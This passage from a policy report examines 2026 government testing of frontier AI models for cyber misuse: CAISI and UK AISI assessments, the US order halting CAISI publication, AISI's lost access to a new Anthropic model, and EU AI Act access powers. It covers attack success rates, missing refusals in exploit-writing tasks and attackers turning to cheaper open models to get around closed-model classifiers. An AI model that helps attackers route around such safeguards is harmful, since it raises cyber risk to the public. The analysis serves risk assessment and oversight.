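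Both answers can be correct. The longer lag describes what developers know how to build. For misuse, the version with classifiers may be the better comparison because it is the one most attackers can get. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused during ten exploit-writing tasks. Someone who cannot get past the classifiers on Opus 4.8 might therefore achieve more with GLM-5.2, even though Opus 4.8 is more capable.

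Price also affects how many attempts an attacker can make. AISI calculated that a full run on "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro at the developers' advertised rates. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, though V4 Pro would not get as far in each. If the attacker ran it on a private computer, its developer would have no usage records of those attempts.

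### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and announced that the weights would follow by 27 July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint cyber assessment on 23 July, but the hosting arrangements limited them to a few tests. Moonshot later released the weights, as TechInformed reported.

The main test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the leading American models averaged 76.2%, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, which was being able to run arbitrary code on the target. The American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

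Kimi K3 finished the attack in "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. It first completed the attack about three months after Mythos Preview did. The lag was about five months in average progress, since Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and Opus 4.6, from February, had averaged 16. The token limit may have lowered Kimi K3's results if it uses more text per step than other models.

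The text of this report does not name the American models, so a modeller cannot tell how much of the 44-point gap reflects the models rather than the test settings. In CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, published six days earlier, the best ExploitBench score was 57.2%, from Mythos Preview. The unnamed models averaged 76.2%, which could be because they are newer or because the test settings differed. GLM-5.2's own score rose from 21.4% to 24.4% between the two reports, more than three standard errors, which suggests that the settings changed at least a little.

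### Results from independent groups

Outside testers have broadly confirmed that the gap is months long, though some found almost none. The security companies Graphistry and Semgrep separately rated GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating cyber incidents and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The institutes tested different skills, writing exploits and crossing a network, so these ratings do not directly contradict their findings. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 a few months behind the frontier on capability and much further behind on safety, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported.

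The Decoder suggested that distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, could explain Kimi K3's weak exploit scores. American officials accuse Moonshot of distillation. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so the copied answers would contain little about hacking. Only testers with privileged access, such as the institutes, would see the skill that failed to transfer, because they can test with the classifiers off. If this explanation is right, safeguards on closed models also slow down open ones. GLM-5.2 is evidence against this as a general rule. Graphistry's researchers suspected that it was distilled too, yet CAISI found a shorter lag in cyber than across all subjects.

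### What the institutes could publish

CAISI's 21-page report on GLM-5.2 is far more useful to a modeller than AISI's pooled results on closed models. It names every model in its main results and reports scores with their standard errors, as well as the token budgets, the agent software, the type of graphics chip and the numerical precision at which the model ran. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's own benchmark results to check its set-up, and disclosed that a prompt from Z.ai had raised the mathematics scores by 5 to 10%. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat the public tests on the same weights years later, when a closed model may have changed or become unavailable.

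The report also gives scores, by name, for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 running without their system-level safeguards. An institute with privileged access can therefore sometimes publish a model's name beside its score.

Even these reports contain little information about biology. CAISI measured how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. Without accuracy data, a modeller cannot estimate how much those answers would help anyone. No developer's contract explains this gap, and the likelier reasons are that the material is hazardous or that there was no suitable test.

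Open weights also don't guarantee quick publication. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI had tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results stalled inside the government. CAISI published its first report on the model eight months later. By contrast, CAISI (2026) published its GLM-5.2 assessment nine days after finishing it, even though the June instruction to stop publishing had already been given.

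## The 2026 order to the US centre to stop publishing

By 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed an executive order on AI security, administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models, though it kept testing them. The government may therefore know at least as much about misuse as before, while people outside it have lost one of their few independent sources of test results.

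### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its third section gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", which the order does not otherwise define. They had to consult the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, through the director of NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI.

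The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Public release could come later. If the partners had the model to themselves for a month, for example, the government would see it two months before the public did. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it over concerns that it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). AISI's quick automated tests would fit easily into 30 days, but its deepest tests take several weeks and might not.

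Readers disagree about what the order lets the director of the NSA decide. After a passage about setting the threshold and sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", it leaves "such a determination" to the director. In a letter to the White House, the Republican senator Ted Budd took this to mean when to share assessments (Budd (2026)), while the law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026), took it to mean which models are covered. The firm's reading fits the wording better, because the threshold is the only thing the passage asks anyone to "determine". If the firm is right, the order puts nobody in particular in charge of sharing.

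Either way, the passage concerns assessments from the new classified process. Nothing in the order tells CAISI to stop publishing its own.

### The halt, and two reports that came out anyway

That instruction came separately, and no written version appears to be public. It was first reported in a Wall Street Journal article of 9 June, also published in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The article's unnamed sources said that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing while the administration implemented the order. They said White House officials were also responsible for the removal of CAISI's May announcement about testing models from Google, Microsoft and xAI.

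According to the article, some administration officials were upset with Cairncross because they thought the order directed a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI had been telling officials that CAISI's power was worth preserving. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. The statement quoted in the article included no reason for the halt.

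CAISI nevertheless published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July and, with AISI, its assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July. The administration may have exempted Chinese models, in line with its AI Action Plan, or temporarily relaxed the instruction.

No further assessment appears to have followed. On 8 November the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research, and reported that Congress had been asking since August why the reports had stopped. CAISI's work has reached the public in other ways, such as through the chemistry benchmark Scale AI released in October.

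### The unreleased framework and the lawsuit

The voluntary framework that the White House finished in August covers only tests of hacking ability, according to The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. On 4 August, officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies, which agreed to it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the framework, leaving smaller developers to guess which models it covered and who the trusted partners were.

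The framework should contain the terms that are missing from the public record of CAISI's own agreements. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) lists rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure among the framework's expected contents. Those rules might show whether a developer can keep an unfavourable finding from the public, which matters to anyone judging government test results.

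More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked Trump to release the framework, Semafor reported. In their letter of 9 September (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026), they praised the administration's efforts on AI but argued that the review process had to be public. The framework was still unpublished the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

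The agencies that received Protect Democracy's records request had ten days by law to decide whether to handle it urgently. Protect Democracy (2026) told the court that Cairncross's office replied on the tenth day, saying it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources for searching its records.

By 15 September, two weeks after the group sued, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had released 132 pages. Protect Democracy gave them to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who found almost everything blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) could report little more than that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. The group's lead lawyer told him that she expected to agree soon on a timetable for further records.

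Even if the request succeeded in full, outsiders would get no test scores, because it excludes classified material. A modeller could use the framework's terms to interpret a government warning, but not to estimate how much a model helps an attacker.

### CAISI's leadership and independence

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, left in April after four days, when the White House asked him to resign. Some officials attributed the request to the administration's feud with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over as acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

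The centre also moved closer to the White House, as the informal reporting mentioned earlier shows. In October, Reuters relayed an account by the news site The Information that the three senior officials due to move to the White House would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said the move was necessary because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

In the same account, a senior Commerce official said that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre six months earlier, which would have been around April. If so, Cairncross was already helping to run CAISI when he told it to stop publishing, and the order did not come entirely from outside. It may have been legitimate management, but such an arrangement would also mean that CAISI had little independence left by June.

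The change of name had less effect. In September, Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* notes that the order did not require changes to existing contracts, so the new name should not have affected developers' agreements with the centre.

Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Events in June give that view some support. On 12 June the Commerce Department's export control bureau ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both models were offline worldwide within 90 minutes, according to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we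 need* reported that CAISI had apparently tested Anthropic's technology days before, but its results seem to have had little influence on the decision. Testers based in the White House might have had more influence.

They might also find it harder to report unwelcome findings, because a director who can lose the job in four days has reason to be careful about contradicting a decision the president has already made. No source gives an example of officials changing a CAISI finding.

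### The administration's case for secrecy

The White House has not publicly explained why it stopped CAISI's reports. Its known arguments are about the classified tests and the framework, but several could also apply to CAISI.

Good tests of hacking ability are useful to hackers. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that detailed benchmarks could give malicious actors a roadmap for evaluating or improving their own systems. A criminal group with the tasks and the marking scheme could compare the available open-weight models and train the best one on the skills it lacked.

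The tests may also contain classified information. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety* reports that the White House has made this argument itself. A realistic simulation of an attack on a power company might draw on what the NSA knows about a foreign state's methods, and a report on how models performed in it could reveal some of that knowledge, even if the report left out the tasks. Keeping the threshold secret also makes it harder for a developer to tune a model to score just below it, though the order lets the agencies share their assessments with developers.

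These concerns had become more urgent by June. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, links the order to how well Anthropic's Mythos could find software flaws, and to the expectation that other companies, including Chinese ones, would soon have similar models. A government that thinks it has only months to repair its networks has good reason not to publish what AI can already break into.

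A pause could also have spared developers confusion about which standard applied, because the NSA and its partners were building a new test and a CAISI report might have contradicted their early results. The Wall Street Journal's sources said the halt would last while the administration implemented the order. That could justify a pause of about two months, but the White House finished the framework at the start of August, and CAISI was still not publishing in November.

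These arguments make a strong case for withholding test questions, thresholds and intelligence, but a weaker one for withholding a model's overall score. They hardly apply to open-weight models, which a hostile state can download and test for itself. They also mostly concern cyber attacks, whereas CAISI's reports have covered mathematics, science and ordinary software work as well.

### How this differs from commercial confidentiality

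A developer's consent to publication is usually enough to lift commercial confidentiality, but not to override an instruction from the White House. OpenAI wanted CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, and it publishes many of its own test results, so companies' desire to protect their secrets cannot alone explain the halt.

The difference is clearest for open-weight models. CAISI can test these without the developer's help, so it has no commercial secrets to protect. But the halt, as first reported, covered model assessments in general. The July reports show that officials could allow such work to be published when they chose to.

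The new classified process may not replace this work, even inside the government. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the framework as being for models whose developers do not release their code to the public. The framework's text is secret, so this description may be incomplete. But lending the government a model for 30 days would make little sense if anyone could already download it.

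### What outside modellers lose

CAISI's reports let outsiders compare models from competing companies, because CAISI tested them on the same tasks under the same conditions. Without its report on DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, a risk modeller relying on DeepSeek's own figures would have expected dangerous abilities to reach open-weight models much sooner.

AISI and private testers still publish, but outsiders can no longer check AISI's new results against the US centre's, as they could with GLM-5.2. If AISI scores an open-weight model incorrectly, there may be nobody with similar resources who can contradict it in public.

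Published results also go out of date. A modeller can project an old score forwards, but the uncertainty grows every month. If the true doubling time of a model's cyber time horizon lies somewhere between d₁ and d₂ months, then after m months without new data:

highest estimate ÷ lowest estimate = 2^(m/d₁ − m/d₂)

AISI's two estimates of the doubling time were 4.7 and 8 months. Projections based on them differ by a factor of about 1.3 after four months and about 2.1 after a year. Actual errors could be much larger, because the formula assumes steady growth, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above the trend.

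Selective publication could do more damage than publishing nothing. Both July reports found that a Chinese model trailed American ones. Suppose CAISI tests ten Chinese models, finds that eight are six months behind and two have caught up, and gets permission to publish only the eight. Each report would be accurate, but a reader would conclude that no Chinese model had caught up. There is no evidence that officials have chosen reports this way, but outsiders cannot rule it out because they do not know how many assessments CAISI has finished.

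Transformer noted that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable describe several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. Outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI found none or could not share what it found.

Meanwhile, estimates inside the government may well have improved. The NSA can combine early access to models with intelligence about attackers, which narrowed the range of estimates most in the invented example earlier. If the government keeps the result to itself, its officials can plan with the narrow range, but hospitals, insurers and state governments will still have only the wide one.

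Officials also lose the outside readers who could find their mistakes. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, points out that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch errors. The Brennan Center argues that Trump's transactional approach to government also gives developers opportunities to plead their case with him directly. Published scores and methods would be one of the few ways to notice if officials altered a result for a favoured company or exaggerated one for a company out of favour.

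### Proposals for reform

The Federation of American Scientists proposes keeping the tests classified but having federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, also assess the standards and the evidence. These centres already work for the security agencies, have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

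This would probably make the government's own estimates more reliable, though it would take up some of the time in a 30-day review. It would do little for outside modellers, who still would not see the results. But they could give more weight to an official warning if they knew a second group of experts had checked the evidence behind it.

Budd's request of 26 June would help them more. He accepted that the NSA's expertise was needed and wanted the agency to work with CAISI, but he asked Cairncross and Kratsios to allow CAISI to publish its research "to the extent possible". His main example was CAISI's work on DeepSeek, which is a sensible place to start because publishing it carries the least risk. His wording is weak, though, because the officials who stopped the reports would still decide what was possible.

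A bill from Senator Mark Warner would replace voluntary access with a compulsory NSA review backed by penalties, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that major developers may decline to take part in the current system, a gap the bill would address. But compulsory access would improve public estimates only if the law also required some publication. The Brennan Center notes that only Congress can create and fund an independent testing authority, whose director could be protected from sudden dismissal.

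Under a modest publication rule, the government could release the model's name, the date, the type of test and an overall score for each completed assessment, after a fixed delay for repairs, and keep the tasks and methods secret. If even the score was too dangerous to release, the government could say that an assessment existed and that it had withheld the result. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, took a similar approach in November when it released its misuse tests of four AI platforms but held back the prompts and methods, as MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reported.

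## Access withheld from the UK institute, and the EU's legal right to access

An institute that relies on voluntary access can test only the models that developers choose to give it. Its estimates of what the best AI can do become slightly less precise if a developer withholds an ordinary model, but come out too low if the developer withholds the most capable one. UK AISI faced this problem in September 2026, when Anthropic did not give it a new model and the White House asked two American developers to delay its access to other models.

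### Earlier disputes

Leading developers agreed at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023 that governments should help test new models before release, but no law or contract required them to provide the models. Politico reported in April 2024 that only Google DeepMind had given the UK institute anything close to pre-release access, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Companies disliked the idea of separate tests in every country. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the company's main relationship was with the American institute.

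In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking commitments it had made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March but took weeks to publish details of its safety tests, and the parliamentarians wanted to know which outside bodies had tested the model and when. Google answered that it was keeping its commitments and that AISI and other outside testers had tested the model. That answer would be true whether the testing happened before release or after it, when attackers could already use the model.

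### Claude Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

AISI was already having difficulty with access by the summer of 2026. Westminster Brief records that a minister told the House of Lords in June that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations to have Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release. But the transcript of the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) records concerns about the testing. On 8 July, the MP Charlie Maynard told the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, that AISI had only interim results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a "compressed testing window", and that it had been unable to verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Narayan disputed the suggestion that AISI had not properly evaluated the models, and offered the committee more detail.

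The US government was also taking more control over who saw new models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relayed a CNBC report in August that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for their lists of early-access partners. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, for approved American organisations only. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says it was the first Anthropic model that AISI had not been included in testing before release. Anthropic presented it as its most advanced model for biology and cyber security, where AISI does most of its misuse testing. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which summarises the Financial Times, reports that some British officials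 suspected the US government had asked Anthropic to withhold access, but had no confirmation. In August, the Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment of the consequences of losing access to the newest models.

Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, wrote to Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He stressed that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and still had long-standing arrangements with the major developers.

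Politico reported on 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head had told CAISI to stop publishing in June, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that American officials explained they wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. One official said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If the policy did cover every new frontier model, either the American review of GPT-6 Astra finished in time for AISI to test it before release, or officials applied the policy unevenly.

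It is also unclear whether the request is the reason the UK institute did not get access to Mythos 5.1. Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have complied with it so far, and Anthropic declined to comment. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* stated that the request had led Anthropic to withhold the model.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had since reversed its request. The Straits Times carried the news from Reuters in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Reuters had no immediate comment from the administration or the two companies. LBC attributed the reversal to lobbying by Narayan.

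*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. Measured from the launch of Mythos 5.1, it was at least 40 days. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models, but he did not list them all (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). The one he named, Gemini 4 Argon, comes from Google, which was not part of the reported request. There appears to be no public information on whether AISI has since received Mythos 5.1.

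### What a missing model does to an estimate

The best result an institute has measured can never exceed the best result that exists:

highest score among tested models ≤ highest score among all models

When a strong model is missing, the measured figure is a minimum. Testing the available models more carefully will not correct the error, which comes from the choice of models.

The missing model can also distort the trend. Suppose developers release four models at four-month intervals, and the models can handle cyber tasks that take a human 1, 2, 4 and 24 hours respectively. An institute that tests only the first three will find that this ability doubles every four months and expect the fourth model to manage eight-hour tasks, a third of the true figure. A line fitted through all four would give a doubling time of about 2.7 months, so the institute would understate both what AI can do today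 and how fast it is improving.

The stated reason for the American request was the security of US computer systems, so officials have most reason to hold the models that are best at hacking. Such errors are therefore less likely to cancel out over time than if companies withheld models at random. If the policy covers every new frontier model, however, the main effect is delay. Assuming steady growth at AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the best model's time horizon grows by about a fifth in 40 days, a much smaller error than the one in the example.

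Delay also lowers the quality of testing. If a developer has a model ready six weeks before release and an American review takes 30 days, AISI has 12 days left. That is enough time for its quick automated tests but not for expert probing.

De Zoete's answer to the problem, quoted by Mint, was that AISI can test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps". If rival companies reach the same level at about the same time, a test of one company's model is a fair guide to its rivals' models. In the spring, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 each completed the same simulated attack in three of ten attempts, which supports his argument. But the argument applies only to capability, because AISI's tests found that safeguards vary a great deal between developers. GPT-6 Astra's resistance to attack is therefore little evidence of Mythos 5.1's.

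The missing result matters less for estimating present misuse than for forecasting it. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to approved organisations in September, so most criminals could not have used it without stolen access or an insider's help. But the best closed models have recently led open-weight ones in cyber capabilities by only several months, so the result would help in judging what open-weight models will soon be able to do.

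Readers can correct for a model missing from UK AISI's published results only if they know it is missing. Asked in January 2026 whether AISI had received models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, the government replied that it gave no "running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament, a website that reproduces parliamentary questions and answers. In March, Narayan (2026) gave a similar answer to a similar question about xAI's Grok, citing "commercial and security sensitivities". Outsiders therefore usually cannot tell whether AISI never had a model or tested it and kept the result private. AISI has acknowledged that its way of choosing systems could miss others that pose a risk.

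Even a parliamentary committee has had trouble getting a meeting with AISI. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete on 7 September that his committee had asked for one in July and had heard nothing definite for almost two months. AISI then proposed a date during the parliamentary recess.

### The British debate on compulsory testing

In October 2025 a parliamentarian asked the government to assess how compulsory testing before release would affect public risk. Narayan stressed AISI's voluntary work with developers in reply, according to Parallel Parliament. The pressure grew in 2026, when Anneliese Dodds, the Labour MP who had questioned the voluntary approach in May, pointed out that AISI's pre-release work had not stopped Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images, Westminster Brief reported. Her example supports wider regulation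 more than compulsory testing, because a test prevents harm only if somebody has to act on the result.

Narayan gave his fullest defence of the voluntary system to the Business and Trade Committee in July. He said that, to his knowledge, no country outside the US had access to unreleased models because of a law. He added that Britain was the only other country that could test closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and he credited this to AISI's skill. He did not rule out legislation, but he thought any new mechanism should have to show that it would work as well as the voluntary system.

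He also argued that Britain's power was limited, since none of the companies was British and the government had no authority over open-weight models from China. "We cannot stop those models," he told Maynard. He therefore thought Britain had to strengthen its defences as well as test models. This is a convincing reason not to rely on a power to block releases, but a weaker reason to reject a right to test, because AISI can already download the Chinese models and a law would need to cover only closed ones.

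Narayan also called Britain's access "very tenuous". Within two months, AISI had gone without access to Mythos 5.1, which supports Maynard's complaint that Britain depended on American goodwill.

A British law would probably have settled the earlier disputes better than this one. A rule that companies cannot sell a model in Britain until AISI has tested it gives reluctant or slow companies a strong reason to share it. But Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 in Britain, so a rule tied to British sales would not have applied. And if the US government forbids a company to export a model, the company cannot also obey a British order to hand it over, and could respond by staying out of the British market. An agreement between the two governments would deal with this problem more directly. The UK and US institutes signed a partnership in April 2024, and UK AISI lists sharing access to models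 among the partnership's aims.

Any law would also have to define what a developer must submit. eWeek asks whether a requirement would cover only the base model or also an agent with tools, passwords and network access. The choice affects the results, because a model that can run programs may complete an attack it could only describe in a chat. The law would also have to specify whether developers must supply a version without safeguards and how long testers may keep it.

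Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to depend less on early access. Among other things, they suggest that AISI do more research on emerging threats and help British companies that test AI systems. These steps would make AISI more resilient, but they would not let it measure a new model before attackers can use it, which is what early access contributes to a risk estimate.

### What the EU can demand

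On 2 August 2026, 25 days after Narayan made his claim about statutory access, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including a statutory right of access. It enforces them through its AI Office, which is a regulator as well as a testing body.

The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Five articles matter most for access:

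| Article | What it provides | Main condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| 78 | Officials and experts must protect trade secrets, source code and security information | They may request only data that they strictly need |
| 91 | The Commission can demand documents and further information | The information must be necessary to check compliance |
| 92 | The AI Office can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so | It must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states |
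| 93 | The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Measures to reduce a risk require serious, substantiated concern from an evaluation |
| 101 | The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The fines cover refusing access to a model |

The AI Office would normally start by requesting documents. Under Article 91 the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, specify what it wants and set a deadline. It can fine a developer for misleading answers. If the documents do not show whether the developer is complying, the AI Office can conduct an evaluation under Article 92. It can also begin an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

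For an evaluation, the Commission can request access through an API (the interface programs use to reach a model) or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This access could be deeper than AISI's. But the article does not expressly mention a version of the model without safeguards, and a developer might argue that officials should test the product as customers receive it. Such a test would measure the share of misuse attempts that get past the safeguards, but leave unclear how much the model's help adds to the chance of success.

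The EU's right of access also works better for models already on sale than for unreleased ones. The Act applies to developers that place models on the EU market, so a model available only to American organisations may fall outside it. A large developer would find it much harder to leave the EU market than the British one, but EU law cannot override an American export ban.

The EU gets its earliest detailed information from developers' own reports. Under the safety chapter of the Commission's code of practice, published in July 2025, signatories send the AI Office a framework describing how they manage severe risks, and a report on each new model. In the model report, the company explains how it assessed the risks, what it did to reduce them, and why it judged the model acceptable to release. The report is due by the time the model goes on sale, although a company acting in good faith can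 send an interim version and complete it up to 15 working days later.

Signatories must also report serious incidents, within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and within five for a serious cyber security breach, such as the theft of a model's weights. These reports could help estimate the number of misuse attempts and the harm per successful attempt, which model tests cannot measure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign and must show in other ways that it complies with the Act.

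The two systems therefore provide different evidence. AISI gets early access to some models but sees only part of a developer's internal results. The AI Office receives a systematic account of those results, written by the developer, which has an interest in how they look, and can check it later.

By early December 2026, four months after the powers took effect, no compulsory evaluation or fine under these rules appeared to have been made public. The AI Office may have used milder tools privately, since the Act lets it open a "structured dialogue" with a developer before it demands documents or access. The Commission had also promised signatories a cooperative first year. Limited expertise is another constraint. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of outside help with testing for dangers such as cyber attacks and biological weapons, a small amount compared with AISI's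 annual budget of £66 million.

### Whether legal access leads to more publication

In principle, a regulator with a legal right to access can be franker than a voluntary partner. AISI has to consider whether a developer will respond to a harsh report by withholding its next model, whereas a developer that retaliated against the AI Office in this way would risk a fine.

However, the Act gives the AI Office no general duty to publish its evaluation findings. Article 78 protects information that officials "obtained" in their work. As with British and American disclosure law, it is doubtful whether that word covers a score the testers produced themselves. The AI Office could probably publish a success rate that revealed no trade secret, but it could also choose not to.

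A bad result may become evidence in a legal case, and a regulator will usually say little until the case is over. The developer will also contest the methods behind the result and its wording. EU law lets anyone in the Union request the Commission's documents, but the Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. EU courts have allowed the Commission to presume that whole files from some other kinds of investigation are confidential, and they may allow the same for AI cases.

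The code of practice also guarantees little to outside readers. Companies must give the AI Office their full model reports, but they have to publish summaries of those reports and of their frameworks only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove sensitive material from the summaries.

The Act improves on British practice in one respect, by requiring the Commission to publish and maintain a list of the models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The list gives outsiders the full set of models against which to check for gaps in testing, though it doesn't show which models officials have tested.

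The evidence so far suggests that a legal right makes access more certain but doesn't make publication more likely. AISI published its first results on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, using access that the company could have refused. CAISI's most detailed reports concern open-weight models, which it could test without anyone's permission. Like the compulsory review proposed in the US Senate, a law granting access would improve public estimates only if it also required some publication.

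The Act could also help the British institute indirectly. Article 78 allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators in other countries if an agreement between them adequately protects it. AISI is not a regulator, so it might not qualify without a new arrangement.

### Other national institutes and their joint tests

Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that similar bodies exist in at least ten other countries, but most have much less access. If Narayan's description in July was right, none of them could test closed models from the three leading companies before release. Japan's institute signed a cooperation agreement on evaluation with Anthropic in October 2025. Singapore's institute took part in the double-blind test, described earlier, of a Google model already on sale. South Korea has an institute, and since January 2026 a law there has required developers of the largest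 models to report to the government on how they manage risk. France's institute coordinates existing state bodies, such as its cyber security agency and the research centre Inria. Canada's institute supports research and has an agreement with AISI to share testing expertise and exchange staff, according to UK AISI. None of the five appears to have published a pre-release misuse test of a leading closed model.

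These countries also belong to an international network of institutes that began work in November 2024. Its first joint test used Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, mainly to find out why different institutes got different scores. In June 2025 the network published tests of two more open-weight models in ten languages, which found that safeguards were usually somewhat weaker in languages other than English. In July 2025 it published a third exercise, which tested AI agents for fraud, cyber attacks and leaks of sensitive information, and examined how settings such as the number of attempts changed the results. Outsiders can use this work to judge how much of the difference between two institutes' scores comes from their methods, but it contains no measurements of unreleased models.

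## Confidential access against public data in bank supervision and intelligence

Because the AI safety institutes appear to have published no misuse risk estimates, nobody can test directly whether their access leads to better forecasts. Bank supervision and intelligence have longer records, and in both fields researchers can compare forecasts made with and without confidential information against what happened. The banking evidence is stronger because researchers tested both kinds of information on the same banks over the same period.

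### Examiners' ratings and public accounts

American bank supervisors regularly visit banks to judge their finances, management and internal controls. They then give each bank a confidential rating from 1 (sound) to 5 (extremely likely to fail soon). The rating was originally called CAMEL, for capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity, and became CAMELS when supervisors added sensitivity to market risk.

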